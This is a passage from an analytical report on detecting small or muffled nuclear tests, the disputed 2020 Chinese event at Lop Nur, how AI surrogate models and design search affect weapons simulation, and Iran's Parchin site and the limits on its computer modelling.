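A small explosion produces a weaker seismic signal, which is easily lost among mine blasts, minor earthquakes and background noise. A country can weaken the signal further by setting off the device in a large underground chamber, a method called decoupling. A bomb lying against rock crushes it and sends out a strong shock wave. In a chamber, the energy first spreads through the open space, so it puts less pressure on the walls and less of it turns into seismic waves. NNSA compares the effect to a stealth aircraft, which looks smaller on radar than it is.

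The strongest muffling on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70, according to a 2012 National Academies report that Liang summarises. The Academies expected a factor of 20 to 40 in other rock. They also noted that a country trying to stay below a detection threshold could not be sure in advance how much muffling it would get. Hot gas may also escape through cracks in hard rock, and Kitov points out that radioactive traces could then expose an explosion that seismometers had missed. A country also has to excavate the chamber, and may have to hide that work from satellites.

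### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

In his speech of 6 February 2026 on the president's "equal basis" order, DiNanno of the State Department dated the alleged Chinese explosion to 22 June 2020 and said that China had used decoupling to hide it. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Eleven days later, his colleague Christopher Yeaw gave some of the evidence for the explosion. According to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which Yeaw located about 450 miles away at Lop Nur. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

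China's ten tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026). Even the weakest produced waves about 140 times as large as those of the 2020 event.

China denied the charge. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's first statement, of 6 February, that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test. In *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Li says this "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless. Floyd's statement does not demonstrate that, because the network cannot reliably identify explosions as small as the one alleged. On 17 February Floyd added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question.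 He said they were far below the 500-tonne level and that nobody could confidently determine their cause from those data alone.

The location is also uncertain. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events about 60 kilometres apart, whereas Yeaw spoke of a single explosion. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, estimates that both lie well over 100 kilometres from the test site. But the signals were so weak that the coordinates could be badly wrong. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the right time. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as an explosion's would be. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same when the data come mainly from one good station, and it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

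Other researchers have not settled the question either. Kitov searched the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020 using patterns from 76 earlier events in the region. His software found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, where the official list had only one. Most occurred during working hours and in places with a history of such events, which suggests mining, but no analyst had yet checked them. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing in the photographs to support or disprove the charge. No other government had confirmed it by 17 February, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish institute PISM. The United States may have unreleased intelligence, but the public evidence does not show that there was a nuclear explosion.

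If there was one, its size depends on how well China muffled it. The formula converts a magnitude of 2.75 to about 5 tonnes for an explosion in close contact with the rock, and any muffling multiplies that figure:

| Reduction in apparent yield | True yield implied by magnitude 2.75 |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 5 tonnes |
| 10 times | about 50 tonnes |
| 20 times | about 110 tonnes |
| 40 times | about 220 tonnes |

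These figures are rough because the formula comes from much larger explosions. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American officials put the explosion at 10 tons. If that was the true yield, the chamber could have muffled the explosion only slightly. If it was the apparent yield, a reduction of 20 to 40 times would imply a true yield of 200 to 400 tons, in line with the preparations DiNanno described.

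The difference affects what Chinese designers could have learned. The National Academies judged in 2012 that explosions below 100 tons are useful mainly for safety tests and for simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country improve its implosion designs.

### The Nevada experiment and the argument over verification

On 30 September 2026 NNSA set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada, mainly to improve its ability to detect a decoupled test. Researchers measured ground motion, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals. They also released radioactive tracers and sampled the air for them, which can show how gas from an underground explosion reaches the surface. They will use the data to check their models and refine the algorithms that identify explosions. Because they know exactly what they exploded, they can check how wrong an estimate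 from a muffled signal would have been. Nobody can do this with the recordings from 2020.

In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France proposed talks with Russia and China on detecting tests of any yield. On 8 October Yeaw gave a presentation at the United Nations that several diplomats called "confrontational". He argued that the monitoring system cannot verify a ban on tests of any yield. The US mission had called the test ban an "unverifiable treaty" when it announced the event. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, considers the prospects for talks "murky".

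Yeaw is right that the network cannot detect every explosion the treaty forbids. Inspectors at the site of a suspicious event could look for radioactive gas and fresh excavation, but no state can demand such a visit until the treaty is in force.

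## What does AI change about simulation?

The weapons laboratories replaced nuclear test explosions largely with calculation, and they now use AI to speed it up. AI can approximate slow simulation codes, search for designs, operate the software, read old test records and help find new materials. Most of this reduces the time and work that simulation takes. A country that wanted to skip tests would also need more accurate simulation, which depends on how much real data its scientists have.

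### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a fast machine-learning model trained to imitate a slower physics simulation. Researchers run the simulation many times with different inputs, record the outputs, and adjust the surrogate until its outputs nearly match the simulation's. The surrogate can then estimate results for inputs that nobody has simulated. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023), the American weapons programme's AI plan, reports surrogates up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation, "with only limited degradation in accuracy", but does not specify how much accuracy is lost.

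Speed matters most when designers need many runs. If one simulation takes a day, a thousand take nearly three years on the same machine. A surrogate model that is a thousand times faster would finish them all in one day. A laboratory could then run far more of the variations it uses to estimate uncertainty.

A surrogate model must first be trained, and Ahrens and colleagues write that a good model typically needs tens of thousands to millions of examples. If training requires 10,000 new simulations, the surrogate saves computing time only if designers want more than about 10,000 results.

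Training a model of a whole engineered system in three dimensions could by itself take an impractical amount of computing. The National Academies' *Research and Development Priorities* (2023) estimated that it would take hundreds of exaflop-years with the methods of the time. An exaflop-year is a year's work at a billion billion calculations a second. El Capitan, Livermore's largest computer, runs at about 2.8 times that speed, according to SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*, so even 100 exaflop-years would take it about 36 years. The figure is probably lower now, because machine learning can use less precise and much faster arithmetic, and training methods have improved.

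A small average error can also hide large errors for some designs. The National Academies noted that weapon systems often behave least regularly as they approach failure, and that data on failures are scarce. A surrogate may therefore be accurate for almost all designs but wrong near the point where performance collapses, which is where designers most need it. They can run the full code there instead if they know roughly where that point is.

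### How researchers train and check a surrogate

In *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion* (2021), Humbird, Peterson and others at Livermore set out to predict the results of laser-fusion shots at the National Ignition Facility, using both simulations and real experiments. They started with 160,000 simulations that colleagues had accumulated over several years, and described each one by seven outputs, such as the number of neutrons and the temperature of the fuel. They then trained a neural network, a chain of adjustable mathematical functions, to compress the seven numbers into five and reconstruct the seven from those. To do this, the network has to capture how the outputs vary together.

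Next they corrected the network with 40 real shots. For each shot they had seven simulated values and seven measured ones. They kept most of the network fixed and readjusted only its last two layers, so that it turned simulated values into measured ones. *Transfer learning to model inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2018) explains that this method, called transfer learning, suits problems with little real data. They then tested the network on the seven most recent shots, which they had kept out of the training.

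The uncorrected simulations were wrong by 110 per cent on average, and the corrected predictions by less than 7 per cent. This is true validation, though on only seven shots. The comparison also exaggerates the benefit of the correction, because the team saved computing time by simulating the metal cylinder around the fuel capsule in one dimension and leaving out the usual adjustments.

The facility's shots differ in so many design features that hardly a dozen fall within any small region of possible designs. But most were meant to achieve high performance and produced similar outputs, which gave the team a reason to correct outputs. The corrected model therefore worked mostly within the range of results the facility had already produced, so its success is weak evidence about designs that would behave very differently.

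### The error that a surrogate inherits

If researchers train a surrogate only on simulations, it can hardly be more accurate than the simulator. Let S be the surrogate's prediction for some design, C the code's prediction and R what the real device would do. Then

|S − R| ≤ |S − C| + |C − R|

The surrogate's error against reality is at most its copying error (the difference between the surrogate and the simulator) plus the simulator's error (the difference between the simulator and reality). Training on more simulated data reduces only the copying error.

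In the toy example with three tested designs, suppose the code uses Model A, the straight line, while the real device follows Model B. At x = 5 the code predicts 50 and the device would deliver 26, so the simulator error is 24. Suppose the copying error is 3 after a thousand simulations and falls as one over the square root of the number of simulations.

| Simulations used in training | Copying error | Simulator error | Surrogate's error against reality |
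| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3 | 24 | 21 to 27 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 24 | 23.7 to 24.3 |
| 10 million | 0.03 | 24 | 23.97 to 24.03 |

A surrogate's error in copying the code can partly cancel the code's own error, but never by more than the size of the copying error. A near-perfect surrogate therefore reproduces the code's error almost exactly. Humbird and colleagues avoided this by using 40 real shots to move their model away from the simulator.

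An uncertainty estimate can still miss major sources of error when a surrogate makes the runs faster. The surrogate lets a laboratory vary a model's parameters quickly, but these had the smallest effect in the implosion study that the National Academies saw in 2013. To cover the larger sources of error, the laboratory has to build rival models, run them at several cell sizes and train the surrogate on all the results.

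### Searching through many designs

Once each evaluation takes little computation, software can search for designs automatically. Researchers at Livermore fine-tuned an openly available language model on the manual of a physics code. Given a hand-drawn diagram of a fusion capsule and a request in ordinary English, the system wrote the complete simulation input, ran thousands of variations and produced a new capsule design, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*.

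In a wide search, the design that scores best is often the one whose performance the model overestimates most. Suppose every candidate would actually deliver 50, and the model's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the best of 10 candidates will appear to deliver about 58, the best of 1,000 about 66 and the best of a million about 74. Real errors are less random, because a model tends to make the same mistake on similar designs, but a search will still favour the kinds of design that the model overestimates.

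Designers can rerun the best design found with the surrogate on the full simulation code, which removes the surrogate's errors but not the code's own. If the design is a fusion capsule, they can then build it and fire the laser at it. Warhead designers cannot run an equivalent test, so they would have to limit the search to designs close to those already tested and give up much of the appeal of a wide search.

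### AI agents, old records and new materials

Laboratory staff spend much of their time preparing calculations and fixing failed ones. AI agents, meaning software that carries out a series of steps on its own, can take over some of this work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* reports that the lab has built agents that install, run, troubleshoot and speed up supercomputer programs while people check the important decisions. The agents save labour and may prevent some human mistakes, but they don't change the physics in the code.

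AI might find something new in the old test records. The Department of Energy plans to have it go through the results of classified experiments and weapons tests, along with related research, some of which survives only as handwritten notes, paper files or photographic film. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Scientific American (*Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*) that the material "no doubt" contained interesting things that nobody had found.

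A rediscovered measurement from a past explosion is worth more than any number of new simulations, because it records what actually happened. But software can't recover data that the instruments never recorded. The results of more than a thousand explosions now serve as training data for AI, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratories have to decide which tests to leave out of training, because a model trained on all of them would leave none for validation.

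The other main hope is that AI will help find new materials. Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, suggested to Vox that it might help find an explosive that is harder to set off by accident or contains no toxic chemicals. Laboratories can test a new explosive directly, without a nuclear reaction, but a warhead containing it would differ from any that exploded in Nevada. If AI makes new materials easy to find, the laboratories could have more changes to certify without any more nuclear test data.

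### Where checking is cheap

AI methods improve by trial and correction, so they advance fastest where mistakes are easy to correct. Mathematics is the extreme case, because a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. An AI system can produce thousands of wrong proofs with little harm, since the checker rejects them and accepts only a proof that works. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

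Weather forecasting has no such proof, but forecasters can check their predictions every day against readings from ground stations, balloons and satellites, so they can spot a poor model within days. Researchers also have decades of these readings to train models on. Rare storms are harder to forecast partly because there are fewer of them to check predictions against.

Warhead designers cannot prove that a design will work or check their predictions against real results every day. The American archive of full-scale tests has not grown since 1992, and new experiments cover only parts of a design. If an AI system proposed a thousand new warheads, designers would have no easy way to find out which ones would fail.

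This is also why impressive results in mathematics are weak evidence that AI can certify a warhead. They show that AI can reason well about equations, but whether those equations accurately describe hot, compressed metal depends on how the metal behaves.

### Could AI make the simulator itself more accurate?

One reason for optimism is that simulator error has several sources, and researchers can reduce some of them without test explosions. One source is simulation cells that are too large. Shrinking them takes more computing power rather than new measurements, but larger computers are becoming less able to supply it. The National Academies calculated that making the cells ten times finer in each direction, in a three-dimensional simulation of explosive, requires a thousand times the storage. Even on an ideal larger machine, the simulation would take at least ten times as long, so a job that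 now lasts several weeks would take about a year. If a surrogate replaces the slowest part of the code, designers can use the time saved for finer cells elsewhere.

Another error comes from simplified models of materials. Researchers can calculate how a small piece of material behaves from basic physics, but this is far too slow for a whole component. They can instead train a surrogate on the results and use it in the larger code in place of the simplified model. The surrogate still has the error of the calculations it was trained on, but that error may be much smaller than the old model's. Ahrens and colleagues want to combine such calculations with detailed measurements to predict the properties of materials.

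AI could also help laboratories learn more from experiments on components. In the toy example, a test at x = 4 would distinguish between the two models far better than one at x = 2.5. Software could search for the permitted experiment where rival models' predictions differ most. Laboratories could then use the result to correct the models, as Humbird and colleagues did, and choose the next experiment.

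Designers already know the results of the old nuclear tests, but a laboratory could also withhold some of them from an AI model's training data and check whether the model predicts them. The trial would be only partly blind, because designers adjusted the underlying physics codes to match many of the same explosions, but it would be more demanding than another calibration.

Laser fusion is the best evidence that this kind of combination works. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes a study in *Science* in which the lab's AI-driven model predicted ignition days before the successful shot of December 2022. A correct forecast of something no laboratory had yet achieved is much stronger evidence than a good fit to old data. However, the researchers could learn from many earlier shots on the same machine, and they found out within days whether they were right.

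The argument is weaker for warheads. The National Academies found that interacting physical processes can produce behaviour that none of them shows alone, so accurate models of every component do not guarantee an accurate model of the whole. Component experiments also do not reach the conditions of a full nuclear explosion. Livermore plans to narrow that gap with a stronger laser. Brad Wallin, who runs its weapons programme, told SIGNAL Media that raising the laser energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules could increase the fusion output five or six times. AI can help interpret such experiments, but it does not remove the need to build the laser.

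In 2023 the National Academies concluded that AI would "likely complement rather than replace" physics simulation. That forecast rests partly on the scarcity of test data, which has not changed, although the enormous improvement in AI since then is a reason to doubt it. A newer Academies report for the Department of Energy still describes large AI models as a complement to traditional scientific computing, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The country most likely to reduce its simulator error with AI is one that already has a large archive of test data and good experimental facilities, because a newcomer that copied the software would still lack the measurements.

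### What the weapons laboratories have done so far

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began combining its machine-learning work on weapons in 2019, in a project called Vidya. The project's aims include better use of sparse data, and the laboratory lists tools for both design and stockpile decisions. The 2023 strategy extended the effort to all three weapons laboratories. Ahrens and colleagues identify the small number of full-scale experiments and underground tests as a central difficulty, and propose filling the gaps with simulated data. By the inequality above, simulated data can make a surrogate match the codes more closely but cannot correct errors in the codes themselves.

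Until researchers can better judge whether to trust an AI result, the strategy limits AI in high-consequence decisions to validated solutions or work that a person supervises. But Ahrens and colleagues would also like AI to help reduce design margins for the conditions a weapon must survive, before experimental data are available. The reviewers of the Reliable Replacement Warhead wanted larger margins because data would be missing, although their main concern was nuclear performance.

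General-purpose AI arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025, when OpenAI staff, with an armed escort, brought a model's numerical parameters in locked metal briefcases and installed the model on the Venado supercomputer, Vox reports. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. By August, Venado was on a classified network where staff from all three laboratories could use it. The purposes NNSA (2025) announced included studying plutonium ageing.

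Demand was overwhelming from the start. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Venado's move to the classified network cut off several unclassified research projects. In July 2026 NNSA (2026) presented plans for two more machines at Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

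Easy access to a capable model could affect how designers acquire judgement, which MacKenzie and Spinardi thought required tests. Ahrens and colleagues planned an assistant trained on classified documents to help new staff learn what earlier designers had done. But AI also takes over the routine work from which junior scientists have traditionally learned. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the AI office at Los Alamos, acknowledged to Vox that the laboratory would have to be "intentional" about training the next generation.

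The largest effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade by connecting supercomputers, experimental facilities, data and AI. According to Scientific American, seven of the mission's 26 published challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. They include faster nuclear forensics, closer links between warhead designers and factories, and an automated assistant that would schedule and steer experiments at Los Alamos's hydrodynamic test facility.

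Vox described Genesis as a $320 million initiative, while Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, put it at $5 billion. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects and Livermore leads 10, mostly on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and materials. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Darío Gil, the official in charge, denied that his office was diverting other research money to the programme.

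Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, writes in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that Genesis will help to improve warhead designs, discover materials and speed up production. He presents AI as support for human experts. He wants the country to be able to field "bespoke nuclear weapons" quickly, and argues that this would discourage rivals from trying to gain an advantage with new weapons. But a warhead made to order for a new purpose would probably differ more from the designs tested in the past, which would make simulations less trustworthy when designers would depend on them more.

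So far, ordinary computing seems to have changed weapons work more than AI has. Wallin told SIGNAL Media in 2026 that the El Capitan supercomputer was about 20 times faster than its predecessor and already had a big impact on design and assessment, but that using AI on it was "something we're just jumping into now". The weapons programme is funding a wide range of AI projects. Those that Sandia leads or joins cover batteries, ceramics, explosives and AI agents that turn engineering drawings into simulations, according to Sandia Lab News' *Early-career engineers leading an AI project for nuclear deterrence*.

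### Aires Tide

NNSA's showpiece is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped flight test vehicle with no warhead. It carries sensors to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. NNSA (2026) announced in June that its laboratories had used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to develop it 15 times more cheaply and seven times faster than by traditional manufacturing.

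Engineers connected an AI model to their simulation tools to work on the vehicle's internal structure. They described what they wanted, such as a support that would hold the payload in place without overheating. The AI then ran simulations, compared the results and offered a choice of designs, according to SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. The engineers could spend their time judging the options instead of setting up each calculation by hand.

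The time savings are hard to attribute to AI alone. Much of the gain came from printing seven nested pieces of the shell at once, which took less than six days. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* gives the development time as five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, compared with about two years normally. That is roughly five times faster, so NNSA's factor of seven must come from a different comparison. Sandia also calls the vehicle a concept demonstrator not meant for production, and a demonstrator can skip much of the paperwork and qualification that slow a real weapon part.

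In addition to simulating Aires Tide, the engineers ran wind-tunnel tests on it, and in May 2026 they dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at about 32,000 feet over Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. They recovered one. The full-size vehicle, which is 11 feet tall, went on display in Washington.

Even these flights tested only part of the design. Without air resistance, an object dropped from 32,000 feet would reach about 440 metres per second, while an intercontinental missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere at roughly 7 kilometres per second. The drops could test stability, shock and vibration, but not whether the structure would survive the heat of re-entry, one of the problems the engineers had used AI to solve.

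Aires Tide also suggests that AI may lead to more testing. The vehicle is meant to collect flight data, and Sandia wants cheaper vehicles so that it can fly them more often. If AI lowers the price of tests faster than the need for them, a laboratory that can test openly has good reason to run more.

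## Could computing replace hydrodynamic tests, and would anyone notice?

Laboratories that test openly may run more tests if AI makes them cheaper, but a country hiding a weapons programme would rather run fewer. Hydrodynamic tests seem like good ones to cut, because simulations provide much of the same information. These tests involve no nuclear explosion, so seismic networks are little help in detecting them, and foreign governments have had to look for buildings, purchases and people instead. In Iran, the best-documented case, international inspectors ended up more certain about the calculations than about the tests.

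### What the test adds to a calculation

A hydrodynamic test uses a device that a workshop has built, small flaws included, whereas a calculation describes the device exactly as designed, with materials that behave as the code assumes. *Challenges accepted* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Los Alamos crews at DARHT, the main American facility for these tests, explode mock weapon parts inside a steel vessel while two accelerators produce x-ray images. The substitute metal in the parts gets so hot that it flows like water, hence the word "hydrodynamic". Like Pakistan's cold tests, the DARHT tests show whether the implosion is even, but not how much nuclear energy the weapon would release.

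The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, regards hydrodynamic tests as a necessary step towards an implosion weapon. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2011) explained that designers can study an implosion on a computer but need explosive tests to find out whether it works.

The measurements also improve the codes. Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote in 2018 that simulations "are only as good as the data that go into them". Its *Arthur hydrotest breaks record with 8 diagnostics* (2025) reports that more than 200 people worked on a recent DARHT test called Arthur, partly to collect data for the computer models that the laboratory uses to assess existing warheads.

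To run hydrodynamic tests, a country needs an isolated firing site or a strong chamber for the explosions, instruments fast enough to record an event that lasts microseconds, and people who know how to use them. Outsiders may notice the construction, the purchases or the specialists. But armies also study explosions to improve ordinary shells and armour, so each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Tests in a chamber inside a building are especially hard to notice, because the chamber contains the blast and any contamination.

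### The building at Parchin

In 2011 the IAEA reported that Iran had allegedly installed such a chamber in 2000 at Parchin, a military complex outside Tehran, and put up a building around it. Member governments had supplied much of the information. The IAEA called hydrodynamic experiments of this kind "strong indicators of possible weapon development" and asked Iran to explain them.

Inspectors had already visited Parchin twice in 2005, after a government told the agency that Iran was testing explosives there. They chose where to look from the satellite images available at the time, missed the building, and found nothing relevant. According to information the agency received later, the building had been in use until late 2003. If so, Iran could have tested there for about three years before any inspector arrived.

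Iran's later changes to the site were much easier to see. The IAEA asked for access to the building in February 2012. Over the next three years, commercial satellites photographed workers covering it, replacing part of its roof and altering its outer walls. Five other structures disappeared, and workers scraped the ground over a wide area, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015).

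The agency's director general finally entered the building on 20 September 2015 and saw signs of recent refurbishment but no chamber. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. Samples from the site contained no explosive compounds or ingredients to support this, but they did contain two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. Iran produced an aerial photograph to contest the agency's evidence. The agency responded by obtaining more satellite images, which again suggested that a large cylinder had been at the site in the summer of 2000.

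The IAEA concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's explanation, and that the work since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened. It did not conclude that Iran had carried out a hydrodynamic test at Parchin. Critics doubted even the claims about the chamber. Truthout's *IAEA's Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims* accuses the agency of standing by its 2011 allegations after having to retreat from some of them. The case rests heavily on intelligence from governments that the agency did not name. But Iran could easily have answered it in 2012 by letting the agency into the building before altering it, so the alterations make its explanation less credible, even if the army had other secrets to protect there.

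The evidence about equipment and the foreign specialist was ambiguous too. Iran admitted asking about a high-speed camera but said it wanted the camera for conventional work and never bought it. The IAEA had no information about relevant attempts to buy equipment after 2007. It confirmed that a foreign explosives expert had been in Iran from the mid-1990s until about 2001 or 2002. A member government said he had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme. Iran said he had come to help make tiny industrial diamonds, a process that can use explosives.

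### The part that continued after 2003

The IAEA was more definite about computing. In 2015 it assessed that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, although the calculations were "incomplete and fragmented". Iran denied ever modelling such a device. It said its explosives modelling was for conventional weapons and refused to discuss it for that reason.

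The IAEA found that Iran had a structure for coordinating weapons work until the end of 2003, and that later activities were not part of a coordinated effort. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, December 4* describes the later work as primarily modelling and calculation. Scientists can continue such work after test sites close, and satellites cannot photograph it. The IAEA had no credible indications of weapons-related activity after 2009.

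Some of the evidence was public. The agency found that passages and some figures in published Iranian papers matched those in the studies that foreign governments had told it about. Iran attributed some of the papers to a researcher who had written a doctoral thesis on the subject, and showed inspectors the thesis in April 2015.

Iran's planners do not seem to have expected calculation to be enough. A foreign government gave the IAEA a collection of documents that included one in Farsi on the logistics and safety of a nuclear test. Iran disputed documents from the collection, saying they were easy to forge, and the agency received nothing further on the subject after 2011.

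### Section T

The nuclear deal that Iran reached with six other countries and the European Union in July 2015 restricted both computing and experiments. In Section T of *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*, reproduced by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), Iran promised not to design, develop, acquire or use "computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". It also promised not to make or use certain detonation systems, or cameras and x-ray equipment suitable for developing a nuclear weapon.

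Iran could use these detonation and measuring systems if the commission overseeing the deal approved them for a non-nuclear purpose and Iran accepted monitoring. The clause on computer models had no such exception and did not provide for monitoring.

The ban on modelling was therefore stricter, but it was also harder to enforce. Inspectors can seal a camera or visit a firing site, but a computer model is a file that anyone can copy, and scientists can use the same code for conventional and nuclear warheads. Whether they have broken the rule may depend on the shape and materials they enter, which an inspector would see only by examining their files.

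The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped allowing the extra monitoring it had accepted. The deal is effectively dead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

### A sentence disappears in 2024

By June 2024, American and Israeli intelligence agencies were studying new information about computer modelling by Iranian scientists. Nobody was sure what the modelling was for, according to Axios' *U.S. and Israel assessing new intelligence about Iran nuclear models* (2024). Some officials in both countries found it worrying, while others dismissed it as a "blip".

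Axios' *Scoop* (2024), published in July, reported that the agencies had obtained the information around March and that it also covered research on metals. The Biden administration had privately warned Iran in June. Iran replied that its policy had not changed and explained what the scientists were doing, which eased some of the concern. Neither country's agencies thought Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had ordered a bomb.

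For years American intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not carrying out "the key nuclear weapons development activities" it would need for a testable device. The July 2024 assessment, titled *Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Capability and Terrorism Monitoring Act of 2022*, omits that statement. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote instead that Iran had "undertaken activities that better position it to produce a nuclear device", if it chose to do so. The public version does not identify those activities.

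The change was hard to interpret even at the time, because in the same month an American official gave Axios almost exactly the assurance that the written assessment had dropped. A follow-up assessment, reprinted in USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran’s Nuclear Advances*, stated that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon as of 26 September 2024. These statements suggest that American agencies believed Iran was learning things that would help it build a bomb but had not decided to build one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a 2026 journal article, supports that reading. It attributes the missing sentence to research on modelling, explosives and metals, which American officials said could "shrink the knowledge gap" but did not consider a revived weapons programme.

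People outside government went further. Yaakov Nagel, a former Israeli national security adviser, told Axios that several dozen scientists were working on bomb technology "under an academic umbrella". He claimed that American and Israeli agencies thought Khamenei had avoided formally approving the work so that he could deny knowing about it.

David Albright, the physicist who wrote the history of South Africa's programme, looked for evidence of weapons work in Iran's scientific journals. In August 2024 he told Lipin (2024), in *Researchers*, that recent papers described simulations useful in weapon design, but that it was "not obvious" from reading them that the scientists were working on nuclear weapons. Three weeks later Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024), in *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, surveyed 157 papers and concluded that Iran was "likely violating" the ban on modelling.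 Much of their case rests on Iran's record of using civilian cover stories, which is relevant but does not show what these scientists intended. They also chose the papers because they seemed relevant to weapons, and without a similar search of another country's journals, it is hard to tell how unusual 157 is.

Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official now at the Carnegie Endowment, offered Lipin three possible explanations. Iran might have wanted to warn its enemies that it was ready to finish a bomb, Khamenei might have relaxed his religious ruling against nuclear weapons, or enthusiasts might have been pushing the limits of that ruling on their own. Levite guessed it was a mixture of all three.

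### How much should modelling change a government's mind?

A numerical example shows why people who saw similar evidence could disagree so much. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that another country has a secret weapons programme. It then learns of one piece of evidence. How far it should change its mind depends on how much likelier the evidence is if the programme exists than if it does not. (All the numbers here are invented.)

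| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if there is a programme | Chance if there is none | Probability of a programme afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published papers on modelling explosions | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| A chamber for hydrodynamic tests with a substitute metal | 50% | 2% | 74% |
| Secret calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield | 50% | 1% | 85% |

The papers are very weak evidence, because a country with good physics departments would probably publish them anyway. Secret calculations of a weapon's yield are better evidence than the chamber because they have almost no other use, which is why the IAEA was particularly concerned about a report of such calculations in 2011. Modelling can therefore be a strong warning sign, but usually only for an agency with a source inside the project. A government that sees only the papers has to rely on what it already believed about the country.

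### From warning to war

In October 2024 Israel bombed Parchin in retaliation for an Iranian missile attack. American and Israeli officials later said the strike had destroyed an active nuclear weapons research facility called Taleghan 2 (Ravid, 2024, *Israel Destroyed Active Nuclear Weapons Research Facility in Iran, Officials Say*). The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged in its *Iran Update, November 15, 2024* that Iran had "very likely restarted" its nuclear weapons research programme. The institute relied partly on the officials' account, so its judgement is not independent confirmation. American intelligence still assessed that Iran was not building a weapon.

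In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began exploring quicker ways to make a crude device. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* describes this suspected weapons work as a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025. The United States joined the attack, bombing enrichment sites. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that the agency had had no information in June 2025 showing a structured programme to build a bomb. Governments can act without proof, and Israel gave more weight to the risk of acting too late.

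The June 2025 attacks hit Parchin and the Tehran headquarters of the defence research organisation that had inherited much of the old programme. They also killed people who might have used the models. In *The Second Imposed War*, a study from an Israeli institute, Zimmt counts more than ten senior nuclear scientists killed but calls the damage to weapons facilities unclear. The Institute for Science and International Security, which Albright heads, puts the total at almost 20 in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, including names from media reports. If weapon design depends on experience that nobody has written down, those deaths may have set Iran back more than the loss of any computer. Zimmt expects that Iran could replace the scientists, but with less experienced people.

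The IAEA withdrew its inspectors after the June 2025 strikes, and American and Israeli aircraft attacked again from February 2026. In a memorandum with the United States in June 2026, Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies did not discuss Iran's nuclear weapons activities in their public threat assessment for 2026, and in October the Congressional Research Service called the status of the nuclear programme unclear. Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium apparently remains in the country, and outsiders have even less chance than before of finding out what Iranian scientists are calculating.

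### Why the best simulators still run these tests

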